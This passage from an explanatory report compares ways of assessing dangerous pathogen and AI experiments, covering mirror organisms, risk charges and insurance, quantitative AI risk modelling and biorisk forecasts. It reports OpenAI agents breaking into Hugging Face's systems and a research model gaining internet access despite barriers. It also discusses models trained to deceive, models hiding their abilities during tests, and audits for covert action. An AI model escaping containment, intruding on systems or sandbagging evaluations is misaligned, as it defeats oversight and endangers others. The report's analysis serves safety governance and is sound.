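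AI reviewers could make it practical to check every negative statement instead of a random sample. In the example of 10,000 statements, ten of them wrong, if an AI system flagged nine of the wrong statements and 2% of the correct ones, human reviewers would read about 209 files to find nine wrong statements. In the random audit, they would read 2,500 files and find two or three. These error rates are invented, but agencies could measure the real ones by testing AI systems on proposals that experts had already classified independently, including difficult cases on which the experts disagreed.

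Consistent answers can still be wrong. If a criterion leaves out an important route to harm, every reviewer and AI system that applies it will miss the same experiments. Applicants could also learn to write proposals that stay just inside the limits. A random audit by people who are free to look beyond the criteria would therefore still be useful.

Such criteria also don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to choose the 10% in the invented question, which is a value judgement.

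### Mirror organisms

Experts reached agreement much faster about mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from one form. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because those defences evolved to recognise ordinary microbes. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Some of the scientists had hoped to create mirror cells themselves. The group recommended that nobody do so unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the goal. Scientists discussed the warning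 at a series of meetings, and 19 months after the article appeared, the US government included the creation of mirror organisms in its ban.

Wain-Hobson contrasts this with the dispute over dangerous gain-of-function research, which has lasted about 15 years. In his view, the critics of mirror life succeeded partly because no powerful institutions opposed them, whereas leaders of the National Institutes of Health had defended the bird flu experiments.

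The estimates were also easier to agree on. Scientists can study mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs, without creating a living mirror cell. Most of the expected benefit is therefore available from safer work, and even a small chance of an uncontrollable organism outweighs the rest. People could agree on the decision even if they disagreed about how likely such an organism was. No laboratory had to stop an experiment that was already giving results, either.

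Scientists still disagree about how far research towards a mirror cell should go. Some intermediate steps, such as building mirror-image versions of the machinery that cells use to make proteins, could be useful for medicine but would also bring a mirror organism closer. Setting a limit too early would block useful drugs, but setting it too late might leave only a few easy steps to a mirror organism.

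The US policy doesn't resolve this. It mentions only the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes, not the work leading up to it. Reviewers who judged each project separately could find that none had more than a tiny chance of producing a mirror organism, and so approve a series of projects that together made one possible. To prevent this, they would have to agree in advance where to stop. The ban also doesn't cover private laboratories without federal funding or the rest of the world, so the agreement depends on many people continuing to follow it voluntarily.

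### A price on risk

The 2017 proposal by Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie would replace the fixed line with a charge. Risk experts would estimate the harm a project might do to the public, and someone would convert that estimate into money. Funders would add this amount to the project's cost and then compare scientific merit with cost, as they already do. The price could come from a risk assessment that the government commissions, or from requiring laboratories to insure against the harm they could cause.

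A project might cost $5 million and have an expected harm of 10 deaths. If the government prices an expected death at $1 million (an invented figure), the charge is $10 million and the full cost is $15 million. The funder can then ask whether the project is better than other ways of spending $15 million, without anyone having to estimate how many lives it will save.

A charge also gives researchers a reason to look for safer methods. If a weakened virus would reduce the expected harm to 0.1 deaths, the charge would fall to $100,000, so a researcher who found that the weakened virus worked nearly as well would save $9.9 million. By contrast, a rule that forbids an experiment only when a safer one could answer the same question gives researchers a reason to argue that no such alternative exists.

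The price is only as good as the estimate of risk behind it. At $1 million per expected death, the published estimates for influenza laboratories give these charges:

| Estimate | Expected deaths per year | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, as corrected in 2015 | 2,000–1.6 million | $2 billion–$1.6 trillion |
| Klotz | 8,700 | $8.7 billion |
| Fouchier, if a pandemic killed 1.6 billion people | 0.05 | $50,000 |

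No laboratory could pay the first two charges, and the third would be negligible for almost all of them. Setting a price therefore doesn't settle the dispute about risk, and it gives laboratories a strong financial incentive to argue for the lowest figure.

Insurance is supposed to deal with this problem by making insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, but it works poorly for pandemics because they are so rare. With house fires, claims arrive every week, so insurers soon discover a bad estimate. If a laboratory has a 0.02% chance of starting a pandemic each year, an insurer that charged almost nothing to cover it would have a 99.4% chance of going 30 years without a claim.

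No insurer could pay for a pandemic. At $1 million per death, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would cost $10 trillion, so the fair premium for a 0.02% yearly chance of one would be $2 billion a year. But an insurer with $10 billion could never pay out more than that. It would expect to lose only $2 million a year and could profitably charge little more, about a thousandth of the fair premium. If the law required proof that the insurer could pay in full, nobody could sell the policy, and requiring insurance would amount to banning the experiment. The US nuclear industry faced a similar problem, and since 1957 federal law has required reactor operators to carry insurance but capped their liability.

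Victims would also have to prove which laboratory was responsible. Seven years after COVID-19 appeared, people still dispute whether it came from a laboratory. If investigators could trace only one in five laboratory-caused pandemics to their source, insurers would expect to pay for only one in five and set premiums accordingly. Victims of misuse would find it even harder to win compensation from the laboratory, because a court might hold only the attacker responsible. Liability couldn't cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

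A charge set by the government avoids most of these difficulties. The laboratory pays in advance for the risk it creates, so nobody has to trace an outbreak or collect trillions of dollars afterwards. The government would need an independent body to estimate the risk, and that body could average several experts' figures to limit the influence of any one expert.

Insurance could still cover smaller accidents, such as an infected worker or a local outbreak that health officials contain. These happen often enough for insurers to learn from them, and insurers would want the complete accident records that the United States lacks. A laboratory with better training and fewer infections would pay lower premiums. By contrast, the 2026 policy punishes institutions for breaking its rules but doesn't make them pay for accidents that happen when they follow the rules.

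A charge also amounts to selling permission. A rich company or government could pay the full price for an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a billion people, and the money would not protect anyone if the experiment went wrong. A society that refuses to accept such a chance for any amount of money needs an upper limit on risk as well as a charge.

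## Assessing AI experiments that could be dangerous

AI developers also run experiments that could help prevent a catastrophe or contribute to one. These experiments are dangerous-capability research, which creates or measures the ability of a pathogen or an AI system to cause large-scale harm. The method for calculating expected harm and expected benefit is the same as for a virus experiment, but AI researchers have fewer records to draw on, and the systems they study change every few months.

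### Three kinds of experiment

A capability test measures what an AI system can do or could help a person do, so that developers and governments know which safeguards it needs. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to try laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI chatbots. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed the three main tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with chatbots, a difference that could be due to chance.

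Such a test can do harm by teaching people a dangerous skill or by showing attackers which system would help them most. Active Site limited the first danger by having participants work with a virus that isn't known to cause disease. However, some of its chatbots had their biosecurity safeguards removed, which would make them more useful to a thief than the public versions.

Researchers also train models to show a harmful trait, such as deceiving their users, and then test whether they can detect or remove it. This is the closest AI equivalent of gain-of-function research, because the researchers create the danger to study it. Someone could steal the model or copy the training method, or the model could act on the trait while connected to real systems. A small, weak model would do little damage if it escaped, but its behaviour may reveal little about a powerful one. Troy Sutton had the same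 difficulty with his weakened H7N9 virus.

Other researchers train biological AI models on data such as genetic sequences and proteins. A model trained on data about dangerous viruses might predict which new variants will evade a vaccine. This would help companies update the vaccine, but it could also help an attacker. Collecting the data can be dangerous too if it requires experiments on live pathogens.

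Leaving sensitive data out of training gives limited protection once a model is public. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic group that excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its model's training data. Within a few weeks of the model's open release, other scientists had trained it further on such viruses.

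A biological AI model can also become more dangerous after its release without anyone changing it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that AI agents may increasingly combine several such tools and run whole projects with them. A reviewer who considered only what a tool's first users could do with it would underestimate the risk.

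### A method for estimating AI risk

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to turn what an AI system can do into an estimate of yearly harm. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, and developed the method on cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. In their example this gives 560 combinations, and they keep a small set that is plausible and represents the rest.
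2. **Break each scenario into parts.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Analysts split the chance of success into the stages of an attack.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** They use past cases and statistics, and an expert in the field checks the figures.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A benchmark is useful only if the best systems still fail part of it.
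5. **Ask experts how AI changes each part.** Analysts pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one, experts suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably do, and estimate the number of attackers, the chance of success and so on. They follow the IDEA protocol, with private estimates before and after a discussion.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer runs the calculation many times. In each run it picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's ranges, so it never multiplies one person's optimism about one stage by another's pessimism about the next.

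With invented numbers and three levels of capability, the results might look like this:

| Hardest task the AI can do | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 5 | 2% | $1 million | $1 million |
| Easy | 10 | 6 | 2.5% | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Medium | 12 | 8 | 3% | $1 million | $2.9 million |
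| Hard | 15 | 10 | 4% | $1 million | $6 million |

At the highest level, no single input has more than doubled, but the expected damage is six times as high, at $6 million. An analyst who looked only at the chance of success would expect the damage to double to $2 million.

Murray and colleagues ran a small check on the third step. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for those three, and the expert objected to all of them. The result is encouraging, but the check involved only one expert and tested whether that expert would notice altered figures, not whether the original figures were right.

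The method probably underestimates the worst disasters. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about an average, so they don't capture rare events far above it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those events separately. For pandemics, where a few extreme events account for most of the expected deaths, that separate model would matter more than the main one. The calculation also leaves out any route to harm that nobody listed. Murray and colleagues think the method would work for biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

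The method is also slow, since a single risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. The team therefore tried replacing the experts with AI systems playing the parts of different specialists. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, the AI panel's probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the AI panel's risk estimates sometimes fell as tasks got harder, while the human experts' estimates rose steadily.

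By contrast, *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found that one AI panel gave consistently higher probabilities than a human panel, by about 13 percentage points, but ranked the tasks in the same order. If that held generally, AI panels would be better at ranking experiments than at deciding whether any of them was safe enough. But in each of two AI panels in the same paper, four of the five simulated experts misread a figure on the briefing sheet in the same way, until the wording was made clearer. When one AI model plays all five experts, averaging their estimates can't remove the errors they share.

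### Applying the method to an experiment

Murray and colleagues estimate how much harm people could do with an AI system they can already use. A reviewer of an experiment has to decide before the system exists, and needs to know how much the experiment would add to the harm. That requires several more estimates:

Expected harm from a leak = chance of a new capability × chance that it gets out × added harm per year × years gained by attackers

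Suppose attackers already have AI at the medium level in the table. An experiment has a 30% chance of producing a model at the hard level, and if it does, there is a 5% chance that someone steals the model. Attackers would otherwise have to wait two years for an equally capable system. Having the model would let them do an extra $3.1 million of damage a year, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.05 × $3.1 million × 2 = $93,000. If the researchers published the model for anyone to download, the 5% would become 100% and the expected harm would rise to about $1.9 million.

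The reviewer also has to add the harm that the model might do on its own during the experiment. The third step of the method doesn't apply here in its usual form, because without AI there is no risk of losing control of AI. The chain would start with the chance that a model attempts something its developers had forbidden, and continue with the chances that it gets past the barriers and that nobody stops it in time.

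The method does not estimate benefit, but its risk model could help to do so. Suppose the experiment has a 15% chance of producing a safeguard two years earlier than safer research would, and the safeguard would prevent $1 million of damage a year. The expected benefit is then $300,000. In this example, the experiment is worth doing if the laboratory keeps the AI model secure, but not if it publishes the model. The reviewer therefore has to decide what happens to the AI model afterwards, as well as whether the experiment should go ahead.

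### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

The best available figures on biological harm come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Of the experts, 27 had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked everyone to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change under 13 scenarios about the abilities of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and under various safeguards.

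The last column below assumes exactly 100,000 deaths per epidemic, so it understates the expected harm:

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 |

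Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their most advanced models off public download sites and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and the law would require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar estimates of how AI capabilities would change the risk.

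The estimated risk levels are harder to trust. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that their estimate for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet when the institute later surveyed 77 other superforecasters and experts for the Active Site trial, the median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two panels may have differed, but people may also give a high risk for an imagined capability and then notice the remaining obstacles once it arrives.

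The second survey also shows how to value a capability test. Before the trial, the median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with chatbots would complete the main tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, although the differences between groups could be due to chance. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together.

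Better forecasts save lives only if someone acts on them. Consider an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Forecasters said they would put the yearly risk of such an outbreak at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others. Suppose there is a 5% chance of that result, and that governments would respond with safeguards that halve the risk. The repeat would then save an expected 0.05 × 0.0035 × 100,000 = 17.5 lives a year. If governments would adopt the safeguards anyway, it would save none. Any benefit would also be short-lived, because a test of chatbots from mid-2025 is weak evidence about the far more capable systems of late 2026.

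### How OpenAI reviews its experiments

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which experiments to run. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI tightened its process in response. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release.

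In a second incident, on September 20, a research model gained limited internet access despite barriers meant to prevent it. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's account.

That account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life into three stages:

- **Research:** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated systems, with no live internet access during frontier training.
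- **Internal deployment:** Employees use the model for practical work.
- **External deployment:** People and organisations outside the company can use it.

A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Reviewers judge whether the protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. An internal advisory group may examine their decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

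Within the research stage, OpenAI relies on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of an activity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that matching the rigor of such documents in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November the company required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The title refers to a central system that can cut off a job's access to the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

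Reviewers use a safety case to approve or reject one experiment, not to rank it against others. When OpenAI moved research to more secure systems after the July incident, it put safety and alignment work first. Ranking research by purpose in this way is crude, because training a model to deceive people also counts as safety research.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, as grant applicants do when they assess their own work. In November 2026 it agreed to let four outside organisations examine its systems. One of them, Apollo Research, is supposed to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI had not given the access it promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research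 officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right.

OpenAI has reportedly also barred most staff from one category of experiment. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, Chen told researchers to stop giving the company's models mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. On the day the news came out, its competitor Anthropic published four theoretical papers in one of the areas concerned, though it said they had no practical consequences for current security. If several laboratories can run the same dangerous experiment, a laboratory that decides not to run it may only delay the danger.

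### The exemption for computational research

The US policy of July 2026, which bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research, largely exempts work done only on computers. As Nextgov quotes it, the exemption covers developing models and software, and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents", unless the project involves an "entity of concern". The policy does apply if the researchers also plan to make the agent they have designed and it would meet the policy's definitions. A White House office will convene a group of agencies to monitor, but not approve, research that combines AI and biology.

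The exemption ends when someone turns a design into a physical organism. There are good reasons for this limit, since a computer file can't infect anyone and reviewing every biological model would include a lot of harmless work. But the exemption depends on the designer not intending to build the organism, and somebody else might build it. Pannu and colleagues warn that a published design is a blueprint for people in places that don't screen orders for synthetic DNA.

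Screening therefore has to provide much of the protection that the policy leaves out. In June 2026, technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called on lawmakers to make screening mandatory for online orders. A narrower exemption could also help, under which reviewers would examine only models trained on data about the most dangerous pathogens.

### Accidents, copying and reversibility

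Records of accidents in pathogen research are poor, but researchers can at least calculate a rate from them, such as four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. For AI, even the number of incidents is disputed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Nobody can calculate a rate from this without knowing the number of experiments. The rate would be 1% if there were 8,000 experiments, but 0.001% if there were 8 million. The incidents also vary in severity, and the models involved may already be out of date.

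AI researchers could collect much better data than virologists can. They can record everything a model does and repeat the same test thousands of times, which nobody would do with a dangerous virus. By the rule of three, 3 million isolated test runs without an escape would put the chance of an escape below one in a million per run, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as it does in tests. Murray and colleagues point out that if models hide their abilities during tests, every risk estimate based on those tests will be too low.

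AI models are easier to copy than viruses. Someone who steals a virus needs a laboratory and the skill to grow it, but anyone with enough computing power can run a stolen model, and each copy is perfect. But a virus that infects one person can spread without anyone's help, while a biological AI model does no harm until someone uses it.

Whether an accident can be reversed depends on where the model is. OpenAI can stop a job on its own computers in seconds, whereas a laboratory may not know for days that a worker is infected. But no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or a virus that is spreading. A quick shutdown also doesn't undo what a model has already done. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags something worrying, which could be long enough for a model to steal data.

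These differences suggest that reviewers of AI experiments should give most weight to who can obtain the model. Keeping a model private, unlike better containment of a virus, limits both accidents and misuse, as long as the security works.

### Existing rankings

Nobody seems to have published a ranking of AI experiments by both expected benefit and expected risk. The Delphi study of 272 experts compared types of AI risk, and RAND's index rated biological software by risk alone. Pannu and colleagues propose that evaluators first test for the capabilities that could cause the most widespread harm, such as a new pandemic. However, they rank capabilities rather than experiments and give no probabilities.

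Reviewers could start by ranking experiments that answer the same question. For example, researchers can use a harmless virus or a dangerous one to test whether chatbots help beginners in a laboratory. If the harmless virus gives nearly the same information, reviewers can reject the dangerous version without estimating the chance of an epidemic. They could make the same comparison between small and large models trained to deceive. They would need numerical estimates only where researchers would learn noticeably less from the safer experiment.
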